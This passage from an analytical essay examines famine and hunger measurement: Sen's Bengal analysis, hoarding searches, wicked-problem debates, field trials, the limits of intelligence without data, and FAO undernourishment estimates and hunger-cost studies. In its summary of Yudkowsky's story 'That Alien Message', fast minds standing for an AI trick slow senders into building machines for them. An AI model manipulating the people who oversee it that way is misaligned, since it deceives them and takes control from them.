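Sen's theory concerns what he calls entitlements, the goods that a person can legally obtain with what he or she owns, including the ability to work. For someone who lives by selling one thing, the most food that he or she can get is

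F = q × p / f

where q is the amount sold, p its price, and f the price of food. For a labourer, q is days of work and p is the daily wage. F can collapse because the labourer loses the job, because the wage falls, or because food becomes dearer, and only the last of these need have anything to do with the harvest. The theory leaves some things out, as Sen says. It does not cover looting, or the epidemics that cause many famine deaths.

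Sen's main case is the Bengal famine of 1943, in British-ruled India. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the deaths at about 1.5 million, while Sen, using the commission's own method, estimated about three million. Japan had conquered Burma in 1942 and cut off its rice exports. That October, a cyclone struck Bengal, followed by floods and a fungus that attacked the rice, and the main winter crop was 83 percent of the previous four years' average. The commission therefore concluded that the chief cause of the famine was a serious shortage of rice.

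Sen recalculated the supply from the commission's own figures and found that in 1943 it was only about 5 percent below the average of the preceding five years and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there had been no famine. He then added wheat, allowed for population growth, and discounted grain that had arrived late in 1943, choosing assumptions that favoured the commission. Supply per person was still nearly 7 percent higher than in 1941.

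The amount of rice that a day's work could buy had fallen. Sen found wage records from a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district. In December 1941 an unskilled man earned 0.37 rupees a day and rice cost 0.14 rupees a seer (a little under a kilogram), so a day's wage bought about 2.4 kilograms. By May 1943 the wage had risen to 0.50 rupees, but rice had risen to 0.78, so a day's wage bought only about 0.6 kilograms. That is roughly enough calories for one adult, with nothing left for a family. Barbers did even worse. By the summer, a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as in December 1941.

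The war brought money into Bengal, but little of it reached farm labourers. Special schemes guaranteed food to more than a million employees in Calcutta, the main centre of war production. From March 1943 the government bought rice for the city at market prices in the countryside, and rural prices then rose very sharply. Some people died in front of well-stocked food shops that the state was guarding, and nobody had broken the law by refusing them food.

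Sen's explanation changes the remedy. If famine is a shortage of food, a government should import grain or grow more. If people starve because they can no longer afford food, the government should also provide them with work, cash or rations, and may have to do so even after a normal harvest. Sen thought Britain and America avoided famine because of social security, and that their average wealth would not have been enough without it.

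### What the searches for hidden rice found

Later scholars have questioned whether Bengal had enough rice. Sen's comparison relies on official crop estimates that Indian statisticians had long criticised, and nobody had recorded how much rice people still held from earlier harvests at the start of 1943. The commission's majority guessed that it was about six weeks' supply, while one member thought that any surplus had gone years before.

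In *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, the economist Peter Bowbrick attacks the idea that newly prosperous groups ate more and priced the poor out of the market. He argues that Sen's sources show no such rise in incomes. If a tenth of the population had gone from eating 14 ounces of grain a day to eating 17, total demand would have grown by only 1.8 percent. Even if a 10 percent rise in price made people buy only 1 percent less rice, that extra demand would raise the price by about 18 percent, whereas in Birbhum it rose more than fivefold. Something else must have contributed, such as a real shortage, fear of one, or the government's own purchases.

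In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010) examined newspapers and official letters of the time. For much of 1943, the authorities in Calcutta, Delhi and London insisted that Bengal had enough rice and blamed hoarding by merchants, farmers and frightened families. If hoarding was the problem, the remedy was to find the hidden stocks. In June, H.S. Suhrawardy, the Bengal minister in charge of food supplies, sent out thirty thousand temporary workers to help village committees do this. On 31 July, the war cabinet in London cited hoarding when it refused to ship large amounts of grain, saying that this would not solve the problem.

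The searches found very little. Suhrawardy first claimed that people had hidden their rice in boats, in carts and in the jungle, the kind of excuse that Rittel and Webber said would protect a failed explanation. He soon admitted that most places had reported a deficit. Critics complained that the search had left out Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, so in August 2,850 officers spent two days checking 250,000 homes and businesses there. Within a fortnight Suhrawardy conceded that the stocks in Calcutta were "not considerable". Delhi's food department reported in September that the district searches had found some 300,000 tons, almost none of it surplus to what the holders needed. Only 43 of July's 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering concerned rice.

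Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall, although nobody can now say how large. One minister's figures in February 1943 implied a gap of 2.4 million tons, and a leading merchant put it at one million. He thinks Bengal could have coped with such a gap in peacetime, and he blames the famine on the decision to put the war first. But he also finds support for Sen's approach. The cyclone and the fungus did most of their damage in the west of the province, while nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths occurred in the east. Across 24 districts, the size of the local crop failure did not help explain the rise in the death rate. The eastern districts normally had to buy rice from elsewhere, and during the famine it did not reach them at a price poor people could pay.

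Bengal therefore supports the claim that explanations steer solutions. Officials who blamed hoarding sent people to search for hoarded food, and the same belief gave London a reason not to send ships. A food shortage and a loss of the means to buy food can also make each other worse. Suhrawardy could not apply India's existing famine relief rules because they prescribed rations and he did not have the food. Paying labourers in cash would have done limited good where there was little rice to buy.

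But evidence helped decide between these explanations. The hoarding theory failed because it predicted large hidden stocks, and officials searched twice without finding them. Sen's point that a modest shortfall can kill millions if wages collapse has held up better than his claim that there was no serious shortfall. The shortfall had a definite size, but the records are too poor to establish it.

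### Whether science is any tamer

Rittel and Webber contrasted wicked problems with the "tame" ones of science and engineering. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos argue that this contrast rests on a caricature. They say the tame problem was a simplified model of engineering from the 1960s, and that natural scientists also face questions without clear boundaries or tests. For example, climate modellers disagree about how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. The question is technical, but the choice of model has large moral and political consequences. Arrhenius and Roussos also call Rittel and Webber's list of ten properties of wicked problems a hodgepodge, so vague that it can cover every social problem or almost none.

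Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, surveyed policy experts and found that they saw few problems, if any, as having all ten properties on Rittel and Webber's list. Rittel and Webber had said that nearly all public policy issues were wicked. The finding is evidence against using the list as a strict definition, but it doesn't weaken the argument about values, which needs only one or two of the properties to hold.

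In *Design, science and wicked problems* (2013), the philosophers Robert Farrell and Cliff Hooker traced the ten properties to three sources: people have limited minds and resources, their actions have interconnected effects on the systems involved, and they work under norms that can conflict. Scientists face all three, especially when they study something unfamiliar and have to rethink both the question and what would count as an answer. Farrell and Hooker therefore put scientific and design problems on one continuum.

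Their analysis is useful for judging what better analysis could do. A faster or better-informed analyst can follow more of the tangled consequences, but it is less clear how greater ability would help with a conflict of norms. Scientists live with such conflicts, for instance between a simple theory and one that fits the data more closely, and still make progress, so a conflict does not prove that a question has no right answer. But scientists can often settle these conflicts by waiting to see which theory predicts better, whereas no later observation will show how much irrigation a month of rations is worth.

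### What trials on poverty can settle

Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". Arrhenius and Roussos counter by citing the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel memorial prize in economics for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty.

Suppose researchers draw lots among 200 villages, give cash to the families in half of them, and compare the two halves a year later. The two halves differ at the start only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. If children in the cash villages are better fed by more than that, the researchers have good evidence that the cash caused it. They can see from the other hundred villages what would have happened without the cash, so supporters of a failed programme can't easily say that things would have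 been even worse without it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that policymakers cannot learn by trial and error. It works best for measures that can be repeated in many places, such as cash grants, school meals or fertiliser subsidies. Researchers cannot randomise an intervention across 200 civil wars. Even a sound trial can mislead when a government extends the programme nationwide, because giving cash to a hundred villages barely affects the price of maize, but giving it to everyone may raise it.

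Udo Pesch and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch scholars who defend Rittel and Webber, raise a different objection in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas* (2020). They reply that policy experiments have real consequences for the people in them, and that calling a policy an experiment lets officials avoid responsibility for the results. They say the same is true of proceeding in small steps, since each step creates expectations and commitments that are hard to undo. These are good reasons to run trials carefully and to compensate anyone they harm, but they don't show that trials fail to produce knowledge.

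The more serious limit is that somebody has to choose what to measure. Suppose a trial compares cash with a ration of iron-enriched flour, and finds that cash raises what people eat by 200 calories a day while the flour cuts anaemia by a third. Both effects are well established, but which programme reduced hunger more depends on whether hunger means too few calories or a poor diet. A larger trial would measure the same two effects more precisely without settling that question.

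### Problems as disagreements between people

The political scientists Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe want to drop the concept of wickedness altogether. In *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018), they argue that a problem is hard when the people inquiring into it are far apart in their ideas, interests and institutions. Negotiators can reduce that distance by breaking the problem into smaller questions and agreeing on partial answers. In their view, a problem becomes highly intractable only when the parties maintain that distance.

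Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, go further. They argue that problems are judgments people make about a gap between how things are and how they ought to be, and deny that wickedness is a property of anything in the world. They classify problems by how certain people are of the relevant knowledge and how far they agree on norms. This separates missing facts from disagreement about goals, as in the case of the minister and the farmers' union. On this view, a problem can move between categories as people learn, bargain or gain power.

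Their approach fits some of the politics of hunger well. In one of their examples, on the UN's development goals, an economic coalition promotes ending hunger together with growth and industry, while an environmental coalition gives priority to the climate, the oceans and the land. Such coalitions can sometimes strike a bargain without either changing the other's views.

However, people can agree and still be wrong. At a food conference in Delhi in July 1943, Suhrawardy warned that Bengal was suffering a very great famine. Delegates from other provinces applauded the suggestion that hoarding was the only reason people were starving. If Suhrawardy had agreed with them, the political distance would have shrunk, but Bengal would have had no more rice than before. Hoppe and Turnbull can answer that surprises reopen settled questions, and that powerful people sometimes impose the wrong definition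 of a problem. But calling a definition wrong, and not just unpopular, requires accepting that some features of the problem don't depend on anyone's judgment.

### The dilemmas behind the ten properties

Pesch and Vermaas think that critics have spent too long on the ten properties and neglected the three dilemmas at the end of Rittel and Webber's paper. These are that society has no theory of the common good that everyone accepts, that better planning methods cannot remove the wickedness of its problems, and that people increasingly insist on fair treatment while disagreeing about what is fair. Any decision will therefore disappoint somebody, and Pesch and Vermaas advise officials to treat protest as a sign of values that the decision neglected.

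The claim about planning methods looks too sweeping after Bengal and the field experiments. Better methods can remove the part of the difficulty that comes from not knowing what causes what. The other two dilemmas are harder to dismiss, and the later course of the Bengal famine illustrates them. By September 1943 Delhi had reported that there were no great hoards, so the old reason for refusing grain largely no longer applied. The war cabinet refused again later that month, saying that it could not divert ships before the next harvest. Its transport minister was already short of ships for the military plan. Leo Amery, the minister for India, had argued that the famine endangered military operations. Whether it did was partly a question of fact, but there was also the question of how much military risk Britain should accept to save how many people in Bengal.

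Rittel and Webber would say that such a question has no true or false answer, because we have no theory for deciding which side is right. But as with the relief officer dividing grain between two villages, neither disagreement nor the lack of a theory shows that there is no correct weight. They may be right about values, but they give no further reason to think so.

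## Missing data and the number of hungry people

Officials in Bengal had to send searchers to find out whether people were hiding rice, because they could not have worked it out by reasoning alone. Some writers believe that most practical problems are like this, and that analysts are limited much more by a lack of observations than by a lack of intelligence. If so, a more capable analyst would help with hunger much less than Kurzweil and Bostrom hoped.

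### Thinking and looking

The American technology writer Kevin Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines that people recognise a machine smarter than any human in February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. The machine could not work out how a cell ages from everything ever written about ageing, because nobody has done enough experiments. Its faster thinking would not speed up a cell's metabolism, and somebody would have to check its simulations against real cells. Kelly expected such a machine to speed up science a good deal, though not overnight. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he restates the argument and suspects that clever people like thinkism because they credit their own success to intelligence.

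Kelly mocked a forecast that a machine would work out how to design proteins within hours. AI programs such as AlphaFold, whose makers shared a Nobel prize in 2024, have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. Kelly underestimated how much a machine could learn from existing data, but he was right that somebody had to collect the data first.

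Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much a task would gain from more intelligence. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then lists what would still hold it back:

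- The outside world moves at its own speed. Experiments on animals take months, and each may depend on the result of the one before. A plant breeder testing maize for drought has to wait for a dry season.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so small errors of measurement grow until no computer can predict much further ahead than present ones do.
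- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can shift.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because a clever enough system could design a better accelerator or an experiment that needs no animals. He also argues that AI would choose experiments and tell people or robots how to run them, rather than only analyze the data it receives. This is a good reply to the strongest form of Kelly's view, since an analyst who lacks a figure can often send somebody to get it. One reader went further in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a response on the forum LessWrong, and asked how anybody could be confident that most of these bottlenecks had no way around them.

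Amodei hopes that AI will reduce hunger through better crops and more efficient supply chains, in a second Green Revolution. He is less confident about poor countries' economies than about biology, because corruption and weak institutions are obstacles. He also doubts that an AI could centrally plan an economy.

### Knowledge that nobody holds in one place

That doubt goes back to an argument about socialism. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) granted that his colleagues had worked out mathematically what the best use of a society's resources would look like. But they assumed that a single mind could have all the relevant facts, and Hayek denied that any mind could. Each person has a few of the facts, and these often contradict each other. In a hungry province, a trader knows which bridge is down, a farmer knows how much seed is left, and a mother knows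 that she has been skipping meals.

Hayek thought that prices do much to combine this knowledge. When the price of maize rises in one town, traders bring more there without knowing why it rose. This fails in a famine like Bengal's, because a labourer with no money does not raise the price of rice, however hungry he is.

Amodei reports a counterargument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now hold enough central data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. That may be true of people who shop and travel, but a family that buys almost nothing and owns no phone leaves few records for a company to study.

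Hayek's argument covers goals as well as facts. The members of a society have to use its resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A planner who wants to end hunger would therefore have to learn both what hungry people eat and what they care about.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks that people greatly underestimate how much a better mind could infer from little data. He makes the case with a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Over about a month and a half, the changes form a message of 4,194,304 ones and zeros, which is less data than a typical phone photograph. People eventually work out the physics of the senders' universe, guess at their psychology, and trick them into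 building machines for humanity. About three days pass for the senders in that time. The humans stand for a fast AI, and the slow senders stand for us.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used what he saw very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

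He accepts that one yes-or-no observation cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. He also accepts that repeating an observation adds nothing, and that an observation that has no correlation with a quantity gives no information about it. Even so, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could pick out one possibility among a million.

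New data plays a large part in the story itself. After years of work on the first message, all the thinking on the planet has failed to settle which of two leading theories is right. One treats the message as a picture of objects in five dimensions, and the other as a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years later the stars flicker again, and the first 128 bits, about two minutes' worth, fit the five-dimensional theory but not the leading versions of the other.

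Physics also suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well. The same laws govern every apple, so a few frames of one are evidence about all of them, but one family's meals are only a rough guide to what a family in the next valley eats. An analyst with market prices, phone records and satellite photographs of fields could estimate hunger indirectly, and a very capable one would probably do it much better than today's statisticians. But the analyst would need to know how closely these signs track hunger, and somebody has to measure that in at least some households.

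### What a survey shows when some households do not answer

The American economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a method for working out how much one can conclude from incomplete data. The first step is to find the answers that are compatible with the data and with the assumptions the analyst is willing to make. The range of these answers is the identification region.

Suppose a team surveys hunger in a province. 70 percent of the households it approaches answer, and 20 percent of those are hungry, so hungry households that answered make up 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent of the total. Among the 30 percent that did not answer, anywhere from none to all could be hungry, so the true rate lies between 14 and 44 percent. In general, if p is the share that answer and h is the rate of hunger among them, the true rate lies between ph and ph + (1 − p), and the width of this range is the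 share that did not answer.

A larger sample does not help with this. If the team approaches 1,000 households, 700 answer, and the luck of the draw could easily move the 20 percent by three points either way. If it approaches 100,000, luck could move it by only about 0.3 points. The team then knows the ends of the region very precisely, but they are still 14 and 44 percent. A supercomputer working on the same answers could not narrow it either. Narrowing it takes better data or an added assumption, as these examples show:

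| What the analyst adds | True rate of hunger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% to 44% |
| Silent households are at least as likely to be hungry as the others | 20% to 44% |
| They are also at most twice as likely to be hungry | 20% to 26% |
| Silent households are exactly like the others | 20% |
| A second visit reaches two-thirds of the silent households and finds 40% of them hungry | 22% to 32% |

Analysts often assume that households that don't respond are like those that do, because this gives a single number. That number could be too low if the hungriest families have left to look for work, or too high if the richest won't open the gate to a stranger. In the table, the second visit shows that it was too low, because at least 22 percent of households are hungry.

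A very capable analyst might find better grounds for an assumption about the households that didn't answer. It might notice from satellite photographs that they have smaller roofs, and that among the households that did answer, those with small roofs were hungrier. This would be a sensible basis for an estimate, but it would still assume that small-roofed households that didn't answer are about as hungry as those that did. The only way to test that is to visit some of them.

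Even a wide region of possible hunger rates is sometimes enough to make a decision. A minister who sends grain wherever more than 10 percent of households are hungry can send it here at once. If the cut-off is 30 percent, the minister needs to send the team back to collect more data.

### How the FAO estimates undernourishment

The FAO estimates the number of hungry people because counting them one by one would require knowing what billions of people habitually eat. For each country, it estimates how dietary energy intake varies across the population and calculates the share of people whose intake falls below a minimum requirement. This share is called the prevalence of undernourishment. In the FAO's notation, it is the area under f(x), the distribution of daily energy intake, to the left of the minimum requirement.

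*Methodological note on new estimates of the Prevalence of Undernourishment in China* (Cafiero, Feng and Ishaq, 2020) describes how to calculate average consumption and the minimum requirement. For average consumption, statisticians usually take the total food supply from national food accounts, subtract waste in shops and homes, and divide by the population. The minimum requirement is the lowest energy intake compatible with a healthy and normally active life for an average person in that country, given the population's ages, sexes and body sizes.

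The spread is harder to find. The FAO measures it by the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. One part, CV_y, reflects differences in income and other social circumstances, and another, CV_r, reflects differences in how much energy people need. They combine as

CV = √(CV_y² + CV_r²)

Statisticians can estimate CV_y directly only from a survey of what people eat. Where there is no recent survey, they infer it from national income, income inequality, food prices or child mortality, according to the World Bank. The FAO also assumes that the distribution follows a lognormal curve, a bell with a longer tail on the high side, which the FAO describes as convenient but inflexible.

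An invented country shows how much the spread matters. Suppose people eat 2,500 kilocalories (kcal) a day on average and the minimum requirement is 1,800. Taking logarithms turns a lognormal curve into an ordinary bell curve with variance σ² = ln(1 + CV²). With a CV of 0.25, σ² is 0.0606 and σ is 0.246. The position of the minimum, in standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, is then

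z = [ln(1,800/2,500) + σ²/2] / σ = −1.21

and 11.3 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. With a CV of 0.30, z is −0.97 and the share is 16.5 percent. In a country of 100 million, the number of undernourished people rises by about 5 million, although the supply of food is the same.

The other inputs also affect the rate. With the CV back at 0.25, lowering the average by 4 percent, to 2,400 kcal, raises the rate from 11.3 to 14.8 percent. Raising the minimum by 50 kcal instead, about half a banana, gives 13.6 percent. As with the almost parallel lines, modest errors in the inputs become large errors in the answer.

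### The revision for China

For years, an outdated figure for the spread in food consumption across income levels in China added well over 100 million people to the estimated number of hungry people in the world. In 1999, China's statistics bureau gave the FAO data on what people at different income levels had eaten in 1996. The FAO used these data to put CV_y at 30.5 percent, and kept that figure for two decades while China grew much richer. The bureau continued to survey households but published only averages. The FAO tried several times to get the household records but failed.

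Cafiero and colleagues worked around the gap by combining two other surveys. One recorded what people ate in 12 provinces and municipalities, but its public data stopped in 2011. The other recorded what households spent on food in 28 provinces and municipalities, up to 2017. They divided each of the 12 areas into ten income groups, which gave 120 pairs of spending and intake figures for 2011. They then fitted a curve that predicts energy intake from food spending, and used it to estimate intake in all 28 areas and in later years. Their estimate of CV_y for 2017 was 14.9 percent, less than half the old figure.

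With the 2017 figures (an average of 2,981 kcal, a minimum of 1,883 kcal and a CV_r of 11.3 percent), the lognormal formula gives an undernourishment rate of about 9.9 percent using the old CV_y and about 0.9 percent using the new one. The FAO reports any rate under 2.5 percent only as "less than 2.5 percent" because its method is not reliable below that.

As a result, the estimated world total fell sharply, although hunger itself had not fallen. The 2019 edition of the UN's annual hunger report had put the total at 821.6 million, according to The Hunger Project's *New Report Explores High Threshold for Affordable Healthy Diets*. The next edition, the United Nations' *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* (2020), put it at nearly 690 million. The UN agencies had recalculated the whole series back to 2000. The revision lowered the level by about 140 million, but the trend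 was still upward, with a rise of 10 million in the latest year.

The reliability of the new figure depends on how well food spending predicts what people eat. The fitted curve accounted for only about half of the variation between the 120 groups. The intake survey also looks incomplete. It recorded averages of 1,330 to 1,789 kcal across the 12 areas, all below the minimum requirement of 1,889 for that year. If those averages were right, the average person in Beijing and Shanghai would have been undernourished. Cafiero and colleagues used the survey only for the spread of intake and took the average from the national food accounts. This works if the survey missed about the same proportion of food for rich and poor people.

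But the old rate was almost certainly too high. Interviews in China about going without food gave a severe food insecurity rate of 1.9 percent for 2016–18. The World Bank's estimate of extreme poverty there had fallen from 7.9 percent in 2011 to 0.6 percent in 2016. Four outside experts reviewed the method for the United Nations and found it sound. The conclusion also holds with a fairly large error in CV_y, since a value of 20 percent would still give a rate of only about 2.8 percent.

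The kind of clever inference Yudkowsky has in mind succeeded here, because two incomplete surveys largely substituted for the one that the FAO could not get. The case also supports Kelly, because reasoning about the 1996 data alone could not have shown how people ate in 2017.

### The newest figures

The United Nations' *Press Conference by Máximo Torero, Food and Agriculture Organization's Chief Economist* (2026) puts the number of undernourished people in 2025 at 645 million, or 7.8 percent of the world's population, with a range of 608 to 696 million. About 309 million of them live in Africa and 292 million in Asia. 2025 is the first year Africa has had more undernourished people than Asia.

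The range is 88 million wide, far larger than the fall of nearly 14 million since 2024 reported in *UN: Global hunger stays stubbornly high as Africa becomes new epicentre* (Raja, 2026). The direction of the change may still be right, because the same errors probably affect both years and largely cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

Comparing one year's report with the next is riskier. The 2025 edition gave 673 million for 2024, according to allAfrica's *Slight Decrease in Global Hunger As Inequalities Widen, Says UN Interagency Report* (2025), but the 2026 edition implies about 659 million for the same year. A reader who compared the two editions' headline figures would conclude that hunger had fallen by 28 million, twice the actual estimate. The 2020 edition warned against comparing figures across editions, because the FAO updates its inputs every year. The figure for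 2019 has changed most. The 2020 edition put it at nearly 690 million, but Raja quotes a group of food experts who say that the total for 2025 is 61 million higher than in 2019, which puts 2019 at about 584 million. That revision is larger than the width of the published range for 2025.

The range also comes from only one way of measuring hunger. The FAO uses another, in which interviewers ask people whether they have gone without food for lack of money or other resources. By that measure, 778.6 million people were severely food insecure in 2025, well above the top of the range. Cafiero and colleagues expected the two measures to match closely in each country. They now do for China, but the global totals differ by more than 130 million people.

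Some of the hungriest places are missing from the data. According to Knowledge4Policy's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), a summary on a European Commission website, estimates of food insecurity stop in 2018 for Sudan and in 2022 for Palestine, and there are none for Somalia or Syria. These countries resemble the silent households in the invented province, though few people would assume that these countries are like the rest. A separate report on food crises covers such places using whatever recent evidence exists, sometimes from only the worst-hit districts. It measures acute hunger in countries in crisis, while the main report measures chronic hunger everywhere. Knowledge4Policy uses this difference to explain how chronic hunger can be falling worldwide while acute hunger rises.

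The systems that collect the data have also weakened. In January 2025, the US government froze most foreign aid, and its Famine Early Warning Systems Network, set up after the Ethiopian famine of the 1980s, went offline for months. Soon afterwards, the government ended its funding of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which had interviewed households in about 90 countries since 1984, although other donors later kept part of the programme going.

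At the press conference, a reporter asked what the aid cuts had done to hunger. Torero said that aid to Africa had fallen by about a quarter in 2025, but that the effect would be very hard to isolate. He said that hunger in Africa might have fallen faster without the cuts, and that governments had adapted and found other money. Jean-Martin Bauer of the World Food Programme (WFP) added that the cuts had also reduced the agencies' ability to collect data on the ground, so they risked being unable to answer the question at all.

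### Famine where nobody can count the dead

Missing data are most serious in famines, where decisions cannot wait. In a besieged town of 50,000, the famine threshold of two deaths a day per 10,000 people means ten deaths a day. If the hospital has closed and families bury their dead at home, the authorities may record only three a day. That count gives a lower limit on the death rate but no useful upper limit.

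A survey could do much better. If interviewers ask about 3,000 people over the past 90 days, they should hear of about 54 deaths if the death rate is at the famine threshold and about 27 if it is half that, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. But the interviewers have to get into the town, and they will find nobody to question in a house where everyone has died or fled, so the survey may miss the worst-hit families.

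The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that UN agencies use to classify famines, allows for missing data. Its analysts can classify an area as in famine on "reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence that it has passed two of the three thresholds and can reasonably infer that it has probably passed the third. In August 2025, the IPC's reviewers classified Gaza Governorate as in famine on this basis. Israel rejected the finding and disputed the data.

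A classification that relies on inference is easier to dispute and more likely to be wrong than one that relies on a full count. But an analyst who insisted on counting deaths would almost never find a famine during a siege, and would often find it only when food could no longer help. The rule therefore has to allow for some inference in wartime. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called famine in two conflict-affected areas in one year "an unprecedented development", according to NE Herald's *Pakistan among world's top 10 hunger hotspots as acute food crisis deepens*. Conflict, which he named as the main driver of acute hunger, is also a major reason why nobody can measure that hunger.

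### Data that are uncollected, lost or yet to exist

Data may be missing because nobody has collected them, because they can no longer be recovered, or because they will not exist until somebody acts. Collecting more data is enough only in the first case.

Nobody has collected data from the silent households in the invented province, so the number of them that are hungry is underdetermined, but another visit could settle it. China's household records are a similar case, except that somebody had already collected them and the FAO could not get access. Permission to see the records would help an analyst in that position more than greater intelligence would.

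When the data needed to settle a question are lost, it can never be fully settled. For example, nobody can now measure how much rice Bengal had at the start of 1943. A better historian, or a machine that had read every shipping ledger and letter of the time, might narrow the range, but a single figure would still depend on assumptions that nobody could check. The same is true of the number of deaths in households where nobody survived to report them.

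Other data don't exist until somebody acts. For example, nobody can observe how far a nationwide cash programme raises the price of maize until families have the money. Kelly's argument is strongest here, and even Amodei's tireless experimenter would have to wait for the market to respond. Nobody can rerun the year without the policy, which was also the problem with the extra police and with Torero's study of the aid cuts. Trials that randomly assign villages to a policy can estimate its average effects, but nobody could run such a trial on the whole world economy of 2025.

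Most questions of this kind are also underdetermined. If present conditions fix how traders and families would respond to the cash, there is a right answer about the price of maize, even though nobody knows it yet. If their response depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about the exact price, only about how likely various prices are, and to that extent the question is indeterminate. This is usually a mild problem for an adviser, because a plan with a 90 percent chance of keeping maize affordable is better, other things equal, than one with a 50 percent chance.

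People may not always know how important their various ends are to them, though Hayek's remark about ends supposes that they do. If they know, a planner could try to ask them. But a farmer who has never weighed six months of rations against irrigation for her grandchildren may have no view until an interviewer raises the question, and a different wording might lead her to a different view. If so, her preference was indeterminate before the interview, and collecting more data earlier could not have revealed it.

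The word "hungry" is similarly imprecise. Physiologists can measure how much energy a body uses at rest or while digging a field, but they can't measure how much digging a "normally active" life should include. Somebody has to decide that before the FAO can set its minimum. In the invented country, a minimum of 1,800 kcal gives about 11.3 million undernourished people, and 1,850 gives about 13.6 million. Both figures are correct, and even a perfect record of every meal in the country would not show which minimum to use.

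## What ending hunger would cost, and for which goal

Economists have estimated the cost of ending hunger many times. *Quantifying the Cost and Benefits of Ending Hunger and Undernutrition* (Fan, Headey and colleagues, 2018), written for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), reviewed four estimates ranging from $7 billion to $265 billion a year. Better evidence should narrow that range if the economists disagreed about facts, such as how much a new road raises farm incomes, but all the estimates could be right if they were for different goals.

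Fan and colleagues attribute the spread largely to differences in objectives, in strategies for reaching them, and in assumptions about what each part of the economy can contribute. The clearest example is the World Bank's $7 billion estimate, which is for cutting the number of stunted children (those too short for their age) by 40 percent and halving anaemia among women, rather than for ending hunger. The money would pay for measures such as vitamin supplements, fortified flour and support for breastfeeding. Without this estimate, the lowest figure is $11 billion, and the highest is still 24 times as much.

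### Four prices for four goals

The $265 billion estimate comes from *Achieving Zero Hunger* (2015), a report by the UN agencies FAO, WFP and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The agencies assumed that people go hungry because they are poor, and that anyone above the extreme poverty line, then $1.25 a day, has enough to eat. They added a 40 percent buffer against bad years, which raised the line to $1.75. Topping up poor people's incomes to that level would cost an average of $67 billion a year, including an extra fifth for administration and leakage. The other $198 billion a year is public and private investment, mostly in rural areas, which should raise poor people's own earnings so that the payments can shrink.

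*Ending Hunger* (Laborde, Bizikova and colleagues, 2016) estimates the least that governments would have to spend to get enough calories to at least 95 percent of the people in each country. It uses household surveys to aim help at hungry families, and a model of the world economy to find the cheapest mix of food stamps, farm support and rural development. It estimates the cost at $11 billion a year, based on detailed calculations for seven African countries and extrapolation to the rest.

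The Ceres2030 project used a later version of the same model. *Ending Hunger, Increasing Incomes, and Protecting the Climate* (Laborde, Parent and Smaller, 2020) lowered the permitted rate of hunger to 3 percent. It also required that small farmers' incomes double on average and that farm emissions stay within countries' pledges under the Paris climate agreement. The estimated cost rose to $33 billion a year, of which donors would pay $14 billion and poorer countries would raise $19 billion in taxes.

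*Cost of Ending Hunger* (von Braun, Chichaibelu and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible measures by cost per person lifted out of hunger, then selects them, starting with the cheapest, until they cover about 700 million people. It does this separately for 2030 and 2040 deadlines.

| Study | Goal | Hunger still allowed | Policies permitted | Method | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO, IFAD and WFP, 2015 | End extreme poverty, and hunger with it, by 2030 | None | Cash transfers, investment aimed at the poor | Poverty gap plus the investment needed to close it | $265 billion, public and private |
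| Laborde and colleagues, 2016 | Enough calories by 2030 | 5% in each country, 310 million people | Food stamps, farm support, rural development | Model of the world economy with household surveys | $11 billion, public |
| Laborde and colleagues, 2020 (Ceres2030) | Enough calories, higher farm incomes and limited emissions by 2030 | 3% in each country, about 170 million people | 14 measures, from food subsidies to research | Later version of the same model | $33 billion, public |
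| Von Braun and colleagues, 2024 | Lift about 700 million people out of hunger by 2030 | None, if the forecast is right | Ten measures that work quickly | Ranking by cost per person | $93 billion |
| The same study | The same by 2040 | The same | 19 measures, including slow ones | The same | $21 billion |

A government could carry out the 2016 plan in full and announce that it had ended hunger while 310 million people were still hungry. The plan stops short of zero partly because the FAO's figures are unreliable at very low rates.

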